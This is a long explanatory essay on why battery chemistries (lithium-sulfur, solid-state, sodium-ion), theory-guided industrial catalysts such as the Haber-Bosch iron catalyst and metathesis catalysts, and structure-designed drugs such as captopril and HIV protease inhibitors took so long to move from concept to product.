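Spurgeon and colleagues blame the slow progress on how researchers tested their cells. Researchers concentrated on capacity per gram of sulfur in coin cells over 50 to 200 cycles, but the fading caused by the shuttle speeds up after about 100. Coin cells can also contain a lot of electrolyte whose weight nobody counts. The weight budget above needs only atomic masses and densities, so someone could have worked it out in 1990. That calculation would not have stopped the shuttle, but it might have led researchers to test realistic cells sooner. Lithium–sulfur did have one suitable use, in the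 solar-powered drone Zephyr 6, which made a record flight in 2008. An aircraft flying through the night on batteries needs low weight more than it needs a thousand cycles.

### Why a good conductor was not enough

A solid electrolyte would replace the flammable liquid in a lithium-ion cell. People also hoped it would block dendrites, the needles of lithium that ruined the early lithium-metal batteries. For a long time, skeptics objected that ions moved too slowly through solids. In 2011 Ryoji Kanno's group in Tokyo, working with Toyota, reported a sulfide of lithium, germanium and phosphorus with a conductivity of 12 millisiemens per centimetre at room temperature, about the same as liquid electrolytes.

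A 30-micrometre layer of this sulfide has a resistance of 0.25 ohms for one square centimetre (0.003 cm divided by 0.012 siemens per cm). Untreated contact between lithium metal and a ceramic can add 100 ohms or more. At a charging current of 3 milliamps, the voltage drop is less than a thousandth of a volt across the electrolyte and 0.3 volts across a 100-ohm contact, so making the electrolyte more conductive would hardly reduce the total.

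In the early 1990s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory made thin-film cells with a glassy electrolyte whose conductivity was several thousand times lower than that of a sulfide electrolyte reported in 2011. Such cells could still last for thousands of cycles because the electrolyte film was only about a micrometre thick and made good contact with the lithium. The laboratory deposited the film in a vacuum, which is far too expensive for a car battery.

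A liquid electrolyte flows into every gap, but a solid one touches the electrode particles only where bumps on their surfaces meet. The particles swell and shrink with each cycle, so contact that was good at first can fail later. Lithium metal also reacts with the germanium sulfide, and the reaction keeps going because its products conduct electrons, unlike the protective film on graphite.

Dendrites proved harder to stop than theory had suggested. In 2005 Charles Monroe and John Newman at Berkeley calculated that a solid about twice as stiff as lithium should suppress them. Many ceramics are more than ten times as stiff as lithium, but lithium still gets through them. It fills tiny cracks in the surface, forces them open and follows them to the other electrode. The calculation left out such flaws, which real ceramics always have.

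Sulfide electrolytes, like Exxon's titanium disulfide, release toxic hydrogen sulfide in damp air, so factories have to handle them in very dry rooms. These rooms are one reason all-solid cells cost three to five times as much as conventional ones, according to Argus Media's *Will solid-state batteries upend the sector?* (2026).

Discharging strips lithium from the surface and leaves small voids that reduce contact. Researchers close the voids by squeezing the cell, often at tens of atmospheres or more. Lithium is soft enough to flow into the voids, but it can also flow into cracks, so more pressure is not always better. The plates and bolts that apply the pressure also add weight to a battery valued for being light.

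All these faults affect the manufacturing yield, which matters because a factory has to sell nearly every cell it makes and can't select its best one, as a laboratory can when it publishes results. Mobility Engineering's *Can Solid-State Batteries Commercialize by 2030?* describes sample cells with 24 layers that the American company QuantumScape showed to carmakers in late 2022. If 99% of layers are sound, only 79% of such cells (0.99²⁴) have no faulty layers. If 99.9% of layers are sound, the figure rises to 98%.

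### The promised dates

Announcements about solid-state cars often conflate two kinds of battery cell. *Semi-solid* cells keep some liquid or gel electrolyte, which avoids much of the contact problem, while *all-solid* cells have none. Benchmark's *Will 2027 be the year of the solid-state electric vehicle battery?* reports that several Chinese companies launched cars at the end of 2024 with semi-solid batteries that used conventional anode materials, whereas most of the long-standing promises concern all-solid lithium-metal cells. According to Argus Media, the industry had no clear definition of an all-solid battery until China's automotive engineering society published one in May 2025. QuantumScape's cells fall between the two, with a solid ceramic separator but an organic gel in the cathode.

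QuantumScape has the best-documented schedule. When it completed the merger that took it public, the company expected production to start in the second half of 2024 (QuantumScape, 2020). Fortune (2020) reported that its partner Volkswagen was looking to make car batteries with the technology in 2025, although QuantumScape had so far demonstrated only a cell the size of a thick playing card. QuantumScape's timeline lists the first samples sent to carmakers in 2022, a further prototype shipped in low volumes in 2024, and a demonstration in a Ducati motorcycle in 2025.

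In mid-2026 QuantumScape's factory in San Jose was still a pilot line making samples. On an investors' call, QuantumScape (2026) described scaling up on a "first-of-a-kind automated line" as "a significant challenge". The company then announced a production line that would make batteries for data centres, aerospace and defence from 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is QS Stock Surging Over 8% Overnight?* (2026). The line's planned capacity is 100 megawatt-hours, which would be enough for about 1,300 cars with 75-kilowatt-hour batteries.

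Toyota has worked on solid-state batteries for longer. In December 2017 it was aiming for a launch in the early 2020s. It missed that target, and TechRadar's *Toyota says it will launch the world’s first solid-state EVs in 2027* covered a later one of 2027 or 2028. In November 2026 the company gave the date as the end of 2028, according to *Toyota Aktie* (2026), an article on the German investor site AktienCheck. That date is within the previous range, so Toyota has narrowed its target but not yet missed it.

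Electrolyte supply may limit Toyota more than time does. Its supplier, the oil refiner Idemitsu Kosan, began building a large pilot plant for the electrolyte in January 2026. *Idemitsu Kosan Aktie* (2026) reports that a second plant, for the raw material, should open in June 2027 and supply 50,000 to 60,000 cars a year. That is less than 1% of the roughly ten million cars Toyota sells each year.

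Samsung SDI plans to start mass production of all-solid-state batteries at Ulsan, South Korea, in the second half of 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Samsung SDI to Start Mass Production of All-Solid-State Batteries in 2027* (2026). The target year has held since about January 2025, when Fraunhofer ISI's *Solid-state batteries for electric vehicles* listed the company under 2027.

CATL, the largest Chinese battery maker, has been more cautious. It considers large-scale production unattainable before 2030, according to S&P Global's *CATL claims large-scale production of solid-state batteries is unattainable before 2030*. EVwire reports that its chief scientist is aiming only for a prototype tested in real commercial conditions in 2027. CATL already sells many conventional cells, so it has less reason than a start-up to promise an early replacement. But Argus Media also expects mass production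 no earlier than about 2030.

*Solid-State Production Timelines* (Hawkins, 2026) compares the claims of Toyota, QuantumScape, Samsung SDI and two other developers with what they had shown by September 2026. All had working cells in a laboratory or test vehicle, but none had run a very large factory line making them for sale. Hawkins concludes that the delays have followed manufacturing scale-up rather than cell chemistry. This fairly describes where the programmes are stuck, but manufacturing and chemistry are hard to separate. A ceramic that cracks in one layer out of a hundred can seem good enough in the laboratory and still cause yield problems in the factory, and a tougher ceramic would help in both settings.

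### Sodium and the price of lithium

A sodium-ion cell works like a lithium-ion cell, with sodium ions moving between the electrodes. In 1980 chemists at Exxon reported a cell that moved sodium in and out of titanium disulfide. Later in the decade, companies in the United States and Japan built complete cells with sodium cobalt oxide cathodes that lasted more than 300 cycles. But these cells gave less than 3 volts, and Sony's lithium-ion cell soon offered about 3.7, so the companies had little reason to continue.

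Some of the difficulties with sodium were real. A sodium atom weighs more than three times as much as a lithium atom, and sodium cells tend to deliver about 0.3 volts less than lithium cells. Sodium also hardly enters graphite, so the graphite anodes used in lithium cells did not work. In 2000 Jeff Dahn, who had earlier got graphite to work at Moli Energy, and David Stevens showed that hard carbon could hold about 300 milliamp-hours of sodium per gram. Sony had used hard carbon in its second-generation lithium cells in the 1990s, so someone could have tried it cheaply with sodium several years earlier.

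Chemistry explains less of the delay over the next two decades. Researchers still had to improve the cathodes, some of which absorb moisture from the air, but few were working on them because lithium was affordable and factories for lithium batteries already existed. CATL's first sodium-ion cell, announced in July 2021, stored 160 watt-hours per kilogram, twice as much as Sony's first lithium-ion cell in 1991. But by then it had to compete with iron phosphate cells, which were also cheap and stored more energy.

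Roughly 20 of the 40 years passed without a good anode, partly because too little effort went into finding one, and most of the rest passed without a customer. The price of lithium carbonate in China offers a partial test of why customers were missing. It rose about tenfold from the start of 2021 to nearly 600,000 yuan a tonne in November 2022, and sodium batteries attracted heavy investment. CATL had made its announcement before most of that rise, so price was not the only motive. By early 2024, when the first small sodium-powered cars were reaching Chinese buyers, lithium carbonate had fallen back to around 100,000 yuan, and sodium had lost much of its cost advantage.

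## Catalysts designed from theory

AZoM's *Combining AI and Automation to Revolutionize Industrial Catalyst Engineering* puts the time needed to discover and commercialise a new industrial catalyst at 15 to 20 years, even though a solid catalyst, unlike a consumer battery, usually stays in one reactor where engineers can monitor and replace it. BASF, the German chemical company, opened the first ammonia plant only four years after the laboratory demonstration. Two well-known catalysts that researchers have since linked to quantum-chemical calculations did well in the laboratory but have not reached industry.

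| Catalyst or process | Concept | Demonstration | Useful device | Reliable product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure ammonia synthesis | 1900–01 | 1909 | 1913 | 1913 |
| Metathesis catalysts of known structure | 1971 | 1980 | About 1990 | Mid-1990s |
| Zeolite ZSM-5 | 1960s | 1960s | 1970s | 1970s |
| Cobalt–molybdenum nitride for ammonia | By 1999 | By 1999 | None | None |
| Nickel–gallium for methanol | By 2014 | By 2014 | None | None |

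### Binding strength and the volcano plot

On a solid catalyst, molecules from a gas or liquid attach to the surface, some of their bonds break, new bonds form, and the product leaves. A surface that binds the molecules too weakly rarely breaks their bonds, while one that binds them too strongly soon fills up with fragments that stay attached. The best catalyst therefore binds with intermediate strength, a rule chemists call the *Sabatier principle* after the French chemist Paul Sabatier. When they plot the reaction rate on various metals against how strongly each metal binds a key atom or molecule, the rate climbs to a peak and then falls, so they call the graph a *volcano plot*.

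Ammonia synthesis is a good example:

N₂ + 3 H₂ ⇌ 2 NH₃

The slow step is generally splitting the nitrogen molecule, whose two atoms share a triple bond. Molybdenum splits it easily but binds the atoms tightly, while cobalt seldom splits it, though it releases the atoms easily. Iron, ruthenium and osmium are closer to peak catalytic activity.

The energy barrier for splitting a molecule tends to fall as the surface binds the pieces more strongly, so designers can use a single binding energy to represent several steps of the reaction. They can calculate this energy for hundreds of compounds and then make only the few whose values put them near the peak of the plot.

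Because the rate depends exponentially on the barrier, the calculation has to be very accurate. Researchers in this field usually give energies in electronvolts per molecule (1 electronvolt per molecule is about 96 kilojoules per mole). The typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.0257 electronvolts, so if the calculated barrier is wrong by 0.1 electronvolts, the predicted rate is wrong by a factor of exp(0.1/0.0257), or about 50. At 400°C the same error changes the rate only about sixfold.

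Standard quantum-chemical methods commonly make errors of 0.1 or 0.2 electronvolts in binding energies. Part of the error cancels when researchers compare two similar metals, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single predicted rate. But the candidates with the highest predicted activity often differ by less than the remaining error, so the calculation can produce a shortlist without showing which catalyst on it is best.

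### Ammonia, from demonstration to plant in four years

In 1909, before anyone had a volcano plot for ammonia, the useful theory was thermodynamics, which gives the proportions of nitrogen, hydrogen and ammonia once the mixture has stopped changing. The reaction turns four molecules of gas into two, so high pressure favours ammonia. It also gives off heat, so low temperature favours ammonia, but catalysts then work slowly. At 500°C the final mixture contains about 0.1% ammonia at atmospheric pressure and about 18% at 200 atmospheres. A catalyst cannot change those percentages, only how fast the mixture reaches them.

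Others had tried to make ammonia before Fritz Haber succeeded. Henry Le Chatelier tried to make it under pressure in Paris in 1901 but gave up after an explosion. In 1900, BASF had asked Carl Bosch, a young chemist, to test a process from Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading physical chemist, and Bosch could not reproduce the results. According to BASF's *Carl Bosch (1874–1940)*, the company put him to work on his own process three years later, but he made no breakthrough.

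Haber, a professor at Karlsruhe, supplied reliable numbers. His first measurements, published in 1905, made ammonia synthesis look hopeless at ordinary pressure. After Walther Nernst disputed the figures, Haber measured again at higher pressure. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Haber, the equilibrium law led him to about 500°C and 150 to 200 atmospheres. In his apparatus, an iron catalyst made about 250 grams of ammonia an hour for each litre of catalyst space, and osmium or uranium made considerably more. He used thermodynamics to choose which pressures to try, but he found the metals by testing them.

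BASF agreed to work with Haber in 1908, saw his apparatus run in 1909 and assigned Bosch to turn it into an industrial process. In *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) describes how his staff worked at the same time to obtain cheap hydrogen, find a practical catalyst and build a reactor that could withstand the conditions.

Neither of Haber's best metals, osmium and uranium, was practical. The world's supply of osmium came to a few kilograms, and the finely divided metal turned into a vapour in contact with air. Oxygen and water spoiled uranium. Alwin Mittasch led the search for a substitute, using 24 small test reactors that ran day and night for years. Bosch puts the total number of tests at 20,000.

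The search went faster than one would guess from that number. In November 1909, months after Haber's demonstration, a sample of Swedish iron ore worked far better than pure iron. Its impurities were helping, so Mittasch's group began adding oxides to iron deliberately. Many of the later tests were meant to improve a catalyst that already worked.

The group had a rough theory, suggested in a patent of April 1910, that the additives form a fine skeleton inside the metal, which keeps its surface from deteriorating. Bosch says that this idea was broadly correct and helped the search, but that a proper explanation took many more years. The recipe is still used, and Andrew Logsdail's contribution to the *Roadmap on Data-Centric Materials Science* (2024) lists iron, aluminium, calcium, potassium and oxygen as the usual ingredients and notes that the activity depends subtly on their proportions.

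The reactor caused more trouble. Bosch's first two production tubes had steel walls about 3 centimetres thick, and he housed them in a reinforced concrete chamber in case of fire. Both burst after 80 hours. Bosch remarks that if he had filled them with osmium, the world's supply would have been lost.

Bosch first suspected nitrogen, because the literature described a brittle compound of nitrogen and iron, but chemical analysis found none in the damaged steel. He had started his career as a metallurgist, so he polished a piece and looked at it under a microscope, which chemical engineers hardly ever did at the time. The carbon that gives steel its strength had disappeared from the inner wall. Hydrogen had soaked into the metal and reacted with the carbon to form methane, which was trapped under enormous pressure and cracked the steel from within.

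Further tests showed that hot, compressed hydrogen always attacked carbon steel eventually. Copper was worse, and gas passed straight through one copper coil after 40 hours. Bosch then stopped looking for a cheap metal that hydrogen could not damage and instead divided the reactor wall into two parts. A thin lining of soft steel kept in nearly all the gas, and a thick outer jacket withstood the pressure. The little hydrogen that seeped through the lining escaped through holes in the jacket before it could build up pressure and attack the steel. It did not matter if the lining became brittle, because the jacket held it in place.

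The first converter with this design dates from March 1911. Construction of the plant at Oppau began in May 1912, and production started on 9 September 1913. Hydrogen still caused breakdowns in unexpected places 20 years later, but by then the process was in use around the world.

Better prediction could have shortened these four years, but probably not by much. Knowing the best iron mixture in advance would have spared Mittasch's group a lot of work, but they had a usable catalyst within months, while the reactor was still failing. The published evidence pointed to the wrong gas, so somebody had to run a tube until it broke. It was fortunate that this took only 80 hours, because if the steel had lasted eight years, BASF might have built the whole plant before finding the fault.

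BASF's circumstances also favoured speed. It had money and an obvious market in fertiliser, and it worked on all three problems at once. It planned to sell ammonia rather than catalysts or reactors, so its own staff could run the first plant and fix early faults. Lithium-metal battery companies, by contrast, had to sell cells that customers could carry safely.

### What a mechanism gave to metathesis

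Olefins are hydrocarbons with a double bond between two carbon atoms. In *olefin metathesis*, two olefins break at their double bonds and exchange halves. Two molecules of propylene, for example, become one of ethylene and one of butene:

2 CH₃CH=CH₂ ⇌ CH₂=CH₂ + CH₃CH=CHCH₃

Industrial chemists came across the reaction in the 1950s. Herbert Eleuterio at DuPont saw it when he passed propylene over a molybdenum catalyst. Phillips Petroleum opened a plant based on it in 1966, before anyone knew how it worked. Many of the catalysts were mixtures of metal salts and reactive additives, similar to those Karl Ziegler had used to make plastics, and chemists could not tell which compound in the mixture catalyzed the reaction.

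In 1971 Yves Chauvin and Jean-Louis Hérisson, at the French Petroleum Institute, published an experiment that did not fit most explanations, in which two olefins met at the metal and swapped halves directly. They reacted cyclopentene, a ring of five carbon atoms, with 2-pentene, a chain of five that splits into pieces of two and three. A direct swap should at first give only products with ten carbon atoms. They found products with nine, ten and eleven, in a ratio of about 1:2:1, as if the end pieces were joining the opened ring at random.

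They proposed that the metal carries one half at a time:

1. A metal atom holds half an olefin by a metal–carbon double bond, and a second olefin approaches.
2. The two double bonds combine into a ring of one metal atom and three carbon atoms.
3. The ring splits the other way, which releases a new olefin and leaves the metal holding a different half.

Chemists could tell from the mechanism that they should make a stable compound that already contained a metal–carbon double bond. With one of these they could study each step and change the groups around the metal one at a time. But they could not tell from the mechanism which metal would be best, or how to make such a compound and keep it from decomposing.

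Richard Schrock made the first compound of a suitable type at DuPont in 1974, partly by accident. He was trying to attach five bulky groups to a tantalum atom, and one of the groups lost a hydrogen atom and formed a double bond to the metal instead. The compound was a poor metathesis catalyst. By 1980, after moving to MIT, he had found that surrounding the metal with oxygen-containing groups made such compounds work as catalysts. His molybdenum catalysts of about 1990 were fast and adjustable, but air and moisture destroyed them.

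Robert Grubbs at Caltech turned to ruthenium. Chemists had known since the 1960s that simple ruthenium salts could open certain strained rings and link them into polymers. These salts tolerated water, which suggested that a ruthenium catalyst might too. In 1992 his group reported a well-defined ruthenium compound, and in 1995 they reported one that was easier to make. Ordinary laboratories could handle the 1995 compound without elaborate protection from air, and metathesis became a routine way to build complicated molecules, including drugs. Chauvin, Grubbs and Schrock shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

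Much of this delay seems to have come from the difficulty of designing the catalyst. The 1995 catalyst is a ruthenium atom with two chlorines, two phosphorus-containing groups and a carbon fragment attached by a double bond. Chemists had been making a suitable ruthenium starting compound since the 1960s, and the reagent that supplies the carbon fragment is older still. A chemist given the formula and recipe in 1971 could probably have made the catalyst within months. But nobody could have calculated the formula with the computers of 1971, and chemists learned what a good catalyst needed from the attempts with tantalum, tungsten and molybdenum.

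### ZSM-5 and the larger template

A *zeolite* is a crystal of silicon, aluminium and oxygen with channels about as wide as a small molecule. Its aluminium atoms give the framework negative charges. If hydrogen ions balance those charges, the channels become strongly acidic and can break or rearrange hydrocarbons.

By the 1960s chemists could steer the formation of zeolites by adding a positively charged organic molecule, called a *template*, to the starting gel. The crystal grew around the template, which they then burned out to leave a pore. A group at the oil company Mobil used a rather large template, tetrapropylammonium, and got ZSM-5, a material with a previously unknown framework. Cheetham and colleagues treat ZSM-5 as a rare case of a major advance from an established design rule.

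The large template probably also explains why ZSM-5 has a much higher ratio of silicon to aluminium than typical zeolites. Each template ion carries a single positive charge but takes up a lot of room, so the framework around it can hold relatively few negative charges and hence few aluminium atoms. According to Cheetham and colleagues, the high ratio made ZSM-5 more resistant to heat and chemical attack, and it came into wide use for cracking hydrocarbons and rearranging xylenes, the raw materials for polyester and other products.

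However, the rule only gave the Mobil chemists reason to expect something new from a larger template. It did not predict which framework they would get. Crystallographers published the structure of ZSM-5 only in 1978, after it was in industrial use. The rule helped because it suggested a cheap experiment to a company that owned refineries and could quickly find a use for the result.

### Catalysts from calculation

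By the late 1990s, computers could calculate how strongly atoms bind to metal surfaces, so researchers could place metals on a volcano plot without measuring every one. Jacobsen, Dahl and colleagues, from the Danish catalyst maker Haldor Topsøe and the Technical University of Denmark, applied this to ammonia synthesis in *Catalyst Design by Interpolation in the Periodic Table* (2001). Molybdenum binds nitrogen too strongly and cobalt too weakly, so a surface with both should bind it with intermediate strength. That would put it near the peak of the plot, close to ruthenium, which is far more expensive.

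The dates make it hard to call this elegant argument a prediction. Topsøe had applied for a Danish patent on these catalysts on 15 March 1999, more than two years before the paper came out. The American version, *Process for the preparation of ammonia and ammonia synthesis catalyst* (Jacobsen, Brorson and colleagues, 2001), reports experiments and does not mention calculations. *Interpolation* also had precedents: Bosch cites a 1910 patent on molybdenum mixtures as excellent ammonia catalysts, and a 1930 paper described one made of nickel and molybdenum. Calculation may have guided Topsøe's chemists before 1999, but the published record does not show whether it did.

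The tests in the American patent show how far the simple argument goes. All of these catalysts worked at 100 bar, and the chemists adjusted the gas flow until the outgoing gas contained 12% ammonia:

| Catalyst, in nitride form | Ammonia, millilitres per hour per gram |
|---|---|
| Molybdenum alone | 20 |
| Nickel–molybdenum | 80 |
| Iron–molybdenum | 85 |
| Cobalt–molybdenum | 120 to 210 |
| Iron–molybdenum with caesium | 540 |
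| Cobalt–molybdenum with caesium | 650 to 680 |

Cobalt and molybdenum together made six to ten times as much ammonia as molybdenum alone, which fits the argument. But adding caesium to the iron version raised its output more than sixfold, well above plain cobalt–molybdenum. Preparation also mattered. The same cobalt–molybdenum starting material gave 120 after heating in pure ammonia and 210 after heating in diluted ammonia. A volcano plot based on one binding energy does not account for the effects of caesium or heating conditions.

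*Novel class of ammonia synthesis catalysts* (2000) reported that the cobalt–molybdenum nitride with caesium was more active than the commercial iron catalyst. Later experiments showed that this nitride can lose some of its own nitrogen to hydrogen and regain it, so the crystal itself may supply nitrogen for the reaction. A calculation for a plain metal surface would miss this. The argument seems to have led to a good catalyst, although it did not fully describe how the catalyst works.

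The nickel–gallium catalyst is a clearer case of design from theory, because the calculations came first. In *Discovery of a Ni-Ga catalyst for carbon dioxide reduction to methanol* (2014), Studt, Sharafutdinov and colleagues looked for a catalyst that would let small devices turn carbon dioxide and hydrogen into methanol at low pressure. Industrial plants use a catalyst of copper, zinc oxide and alumina at 50 to 100 bar. The researchers calculated which compounds should be both stable and close to the peak of the volcano, and nickel–gallium stood out. They then made several nickel–gallium compounds, and the one with five nickel atoms to three of gallium performed best. At ambient pressure it made at least as much methanol as the copper catalyst and considerably less unwanted carbon monoxide.

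The comparison somewhat favours the new catalyst because, as Studt and colleagues point out, manufacturers optimised the copper catalyst for high pressure and a gas rich in carbon monoxide. Thermodynamics also limits how much methanol any catalyst can produce. Like ammonia synthesis, the reaction turns four molecules into two, and at 200°C and atmospheric pressure the final mixture contains well under 1% methanol. A device would have to remove the methanol continuously and recycle nearly all the gas. SciTechDaily reported that the researchers thought their catalyst could eventually be scaled up, though many hurdles remained before the whole process would be carbon-neutral.

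There is no public record of an industrial plant running on either catalyst by October 2026, though a company might use a catalyst without announcing how it found it. Cobalt–molybdenum, at 27 years from its patent application, has passed the usual 15 to 20 years, but nickel–gallium has not. Calculation also helps chemists understand and improve existing catalysts, and *Achievements and Expectations in the Field of Computational Heterogeneous Catalysis* describes a growing influence of this kind on industrial systems. *Computational Design of Catalysts with Experimental Validation* (2024) finds that designing a new catalyst has proved harder than explaining a known one, although successes are becoming more common.

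One reason is the number of things a calculation has to include. Logsdail's chapter in the *Roadmap on Data-Centric Materials Science* lists the composition, the different surfaces of each crystal, the surrounding gas or liquid, the steps of the reaction, and the effects of temperature and pressure. There are soon more combinations than researchers can compute or test.

New catalysts also have to compete with established ones. The iron catalyst for ammonia is cheap and can last more than ten years, and a plant owner who replaces it with something untried risks an expensive shutdown. Ruthenium on carbon, which BP developed by experiment in the 1970s, went into use in a Canadian ammonia plant in 1992, but it had to be much more active than iron to justify its price. Most of the world's ammonia plants still use iron.

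The American start-up Copernic Catalysts is now trying to replace iron with another catalyst made of cheap metals, which it developed by combining rapid experiments with simulations from the software company Schrödinger. Copernic believes the catalyst is the best of its kind since the original ammonia catalyst, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Copernic Catalysts announces ammonia catalyst milestone in research collaboration with Schrödinger* (2025). In 2025 the company was scaling up production and planning one or more pilot tests for 2026 or 2027. In May 2026 its partner SiC Systems (2026) announced that the two companies would approach ammonia producers about using the catalyst at pilot and commercial scale.

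## Captopril, HIV protease inhibitors and imatinib

Many drugs work by blocking an enzyme. Captopril lowers blood pressure by blocking an enzyme that makes a hormone that narrows blood vessels. Saquinavir blocks an enzyme that HIV needs to become infectious. Imatinib blocks an overactive enzyme in the cells of chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. All three drugs have a reputation as products of rational design, but their designers knew very different amounts about the shape of the target enzyme.

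### Fitting a molecule to a protein

In structure-based design, chemists start from the three-dimensional structure of a *target* protein, which they usually get by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein. If the target is an enzyme, they look for a molecule that fits its *active site*, the pocket where the reaction takes place. This molecule, called an *inhibitor*, keeps out the one that the enzyme normally works on.

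Chemists measure an inhibitor's strength by its *IC₅₀*, the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity. In the simplest case, the fraction of activity left at concentration *c* is

1 / (1 + *c*/IC₅₀)

so it takes nine times the IC₅₀ to cut the activity to a tenth. A low IC₅₀ means a strong inhibitor, and good drugs often have values of a few nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre). Binding follows the same exponential rule as reaction rates, so one well-placed group of atoms can lower the IC₅₀ tenfold.

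To work as a drug, a strong inhibitor also needs *selectivity*, meaning that it blocks the target at much lower concentrations than it blocks other proteins. If the IC₅₀ is 10 nanomolar for the target and 1,000 nanomolar for a related enzyme, the inhibitor is 100-fold selective. A drug taken as a pill also needs good *oral bioavailability*, the share of a swallowed dose that reaches the bloodstream. The molecule has to dissolve, cross the gut wall and get past the liver, which breaks down many foreign substances. Knowing the shape of the target's active site helps chemists little with these steps.

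### Captopril and a borrowed active site

When blood pressure falls, the kidneys release the enzyme renin, which produces angiotensin I, a chain of ten amino acids. Angiotensin-converting enzyme (ACE) cuts off the last two, leaving angiotensin II, which narrows the blood vessels. In the late 1960s, most specialists doubted that this system had much to do with ordinary high blood pressure.

David Cushman, a biochemist at the American drug company Squibb, began studying ACE in 1967 at the suggestion of John Vane, a consultant to the company. The usual test for the enzyme, which measured how strongly its product made a piece of muscle contract, was slow and imprecise. Cushman devised a quicker one based on light absorption.

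The first good ACE inhibitors came from the venom of a Brazilian pit viper. Sergio Ferreira described a mixture of peptides (short chains of amino acids) in the venom in 1965, and Mick Bakhle showed in 1968 that the mixture blocked ACE. Cushman and Miguel Ondetti, a peptide chemist at Squibb, isolated six of the peptides. The best of them, teprotide, lowered blood pressure in patients, but it was expensive and did not work by mouth. Cushman and Ondetti (1991) recall in *History of the Design of Captopril and Related Inhibitors* that Squibb dropped teprotide after 1973 for lack of commercial interest and that they were drifting into other work. They had also tested about 2,000 assorted compounds since 1970 without finding a specific inhibitor.

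On 13 March 1974 they met to discuss a paper by Larry Byers and Richard Wolfenden about a different enzyme, carboxypeptidase A. It cuts one amino acid off the end of a protein chain, and crystallographers had already worked out its structure, which has a zinc ion in the active site. Byers and Wolfenden had found an unusually strong inhibitor, benzylsuccinic acid. Cushman and Ondetti reasoned as follows:

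1. ACE probably contains zinc too. Chemicals that capture metal ions stopped it working, and adding zinc, cobalt or manganese restored it.
2. Benzylsuccinic acid has two acid groups. One presumably binds where the end of the protein chain would, and the other binds the zinc.
3. ACE cuts off two amino acids instead of one, so the gap between those two places must be longer by one amino acid.
4. An inhibitor of ACE should therefore look like benzylsuccinic acid with an amino acid added. The work on venom peptides suggested ending it with proline.

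Their first compound, succinyl-proline, was about 30,000 times weaker than captopril. But on a strip of guinea pig gut, it acted as an ACE inhibitor should. It reduced the contractions that angiotensin I causes, increased those from bradykinin (which ACE normally destroys) and did not change the effects of other substances. None of the 2,000 random compounds had done this. Adding a methyl group made it about 15 times stronger, and by 31 March 1975 they had a compound that worked by mouth in rats.

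Most of the remaining effort went into the group that binds the zinc. Replacing the carboxyl (acid) group with a thiol (a sulfur atom and a hydrogen atom) made the inhibitor 2,000 times stronger. Cushman and Ondetti's *Design of angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors* (1999) gives the gain as 1,000-fold, but the larger figure agrees better with the others, since 15 times 2,000 is 30,000. A 2,000-fold gain corresponds to about 19 kilojoules per mole, roughly a twentieth of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. The new inhibitor was captopril, which came a year and a half after the meeting.

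Cushman and Ondetti, with two assistants, made about 60 compounds in developing captopril. The contrast between these 60 designed compounds and the 2,000 random ones is one of the clearest demonstrations of design intelligence in the history of drugs, though the 60 also benefited from six years' work on venom and test methods. The evidence is unusually good because a handwritten memo records the meeting. Captopril is a fifth the size of teprotide, which helps to explain why it works as a pill. DrugCentral, a database of medicines, lists its oral bioavailability as 69%.

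*Crystal structure of the human angiotensin-converting enzyme-lisinopril complex* (2003) reported the first structure of ACE, almost 30 years after that meeting. ACE bears little overall resemblance to carboxypeptidase A, but Cushman and Ondetti had borrowed only the chemistry around the zinc and the spacing of a few pockets, and those assumptions held. The structure would have been very hard to determine in 1974. Acharya, Gregory and Sturrock (2024), in *Advances in the structural basis for angiotensin-1 converting enzyme (ACE) inhibitors*, explain that sugars make up 30% of the weight of ACE's outer part and that a flexible chain joins its two halves, both of which hinder crystallisation. Crystallographers got round this by working on the halves separately.

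The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved captopril on 6 April 1981. At first doctors gave it only to patients with very high blood pressure. A Veterans Administration group reported in *Captopril* that lower doses than earlier studies had used also worked, with less risk of side effects. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported a later label change that made captopril a first treatment for all degrees of high blood pressure in patients with healthy kidneys. Acharya and colleagues link ACE inhibitors that contain a thiol, as captopril does, to rashes and a shortage of white blood cells, especially in people with kidney disease. For enalapril and lisinopril, Merck went back to a carboxyl group and made up for its weaker binding to the zinc with extra contacts elsewhere in the active site.

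### HIV protease and the shape of a reaction

HIV research moved much faster. Doctors described AIDS in 1981, virologists isolated the virus in 1983, and several groups published its genetic sequence in early 1985. The virus makes many of its proteins as long chains, and a protease (a protein-cutting enzyme) has to cut them apart before new virus particles can infect a cell. In 1988 scientists at Merck disabled the protease by changing one amino acid, and the resulting particles were not infectious.

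By then researchers had a fair idea of the enzyme's structure. *Protein crystallography and drug discovery*, a set of recollections by the crystallographer Tom Blundell, describes how he and two other groups proposed in 1978 that the ancestor of the digestive enzyme pepsin was a pair of identical, separate chains. Pepsin has two halves of similar shape, each containing the same sequence of three amino acids. In 1985 that sequence was also found in the protease of HIV, whose chain is only about as long as half of pepsin, so the viral enzyme seemed to be such a pair. Laurence Pearl and William Taylor published a model of it in 1987, and X-ray structures followed in 1989.

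The enzyme's resemblance to others in its family also suggested how to block it. To cut a protein, the enzyme adds water to a link in the chain, which briefly gives the carbon atom there four neighbours instead of three. Enzymes speed up reactions by binding this kind of short-lived arrangement, called a *transition state*, more tightly than they bind the molecule before or after. A stable molecule with a similar arrangement should therefore bind very strongly and stay bound, because the enzyme cannot cut it.

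Chemists researching blood pressure had been using this idea for years against renin, an enzyme in the same family as pepsin. *Molecular Basis for Drug Resistance in HIV-1 Protease* describes how that work and pepstatin, a natural inhibitor, gave designers of HIV protease inhibitors their starting points.

Chemists at Roche replaced the link that the enzyme would cut with a hydroxyethylamine group. The group's oxygen and hydrogen sit between the two acidic amino acids that do the cutting, roughly where the water that splits the link would be. The chemists chose a link next to proline because HIV protease is unusual in cutting there, as *Current and Novel Inhibitors of HIV Protease* explains. This made the inhibitor less likely to block human enzymes.

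Saquinavir was probably designed without a crystal structure of the enzyme with an inhibitor bound. The first such structure appeared in December 1989, and Roche published its compounds in April 1990, which leaves four months to design, make and test them. The sequence, the model and the renin work were probably enough. *HIV Protease*, a historical review, nevertheless attributes saquinavir and all the later drugs to structures of the enzyme with inhibitors bound. Later drugs clearly did depend on crystal structures. Abbott Laboratories, for example, used the enzyme's two matching halves to design inhibitors with matching halves of their own.

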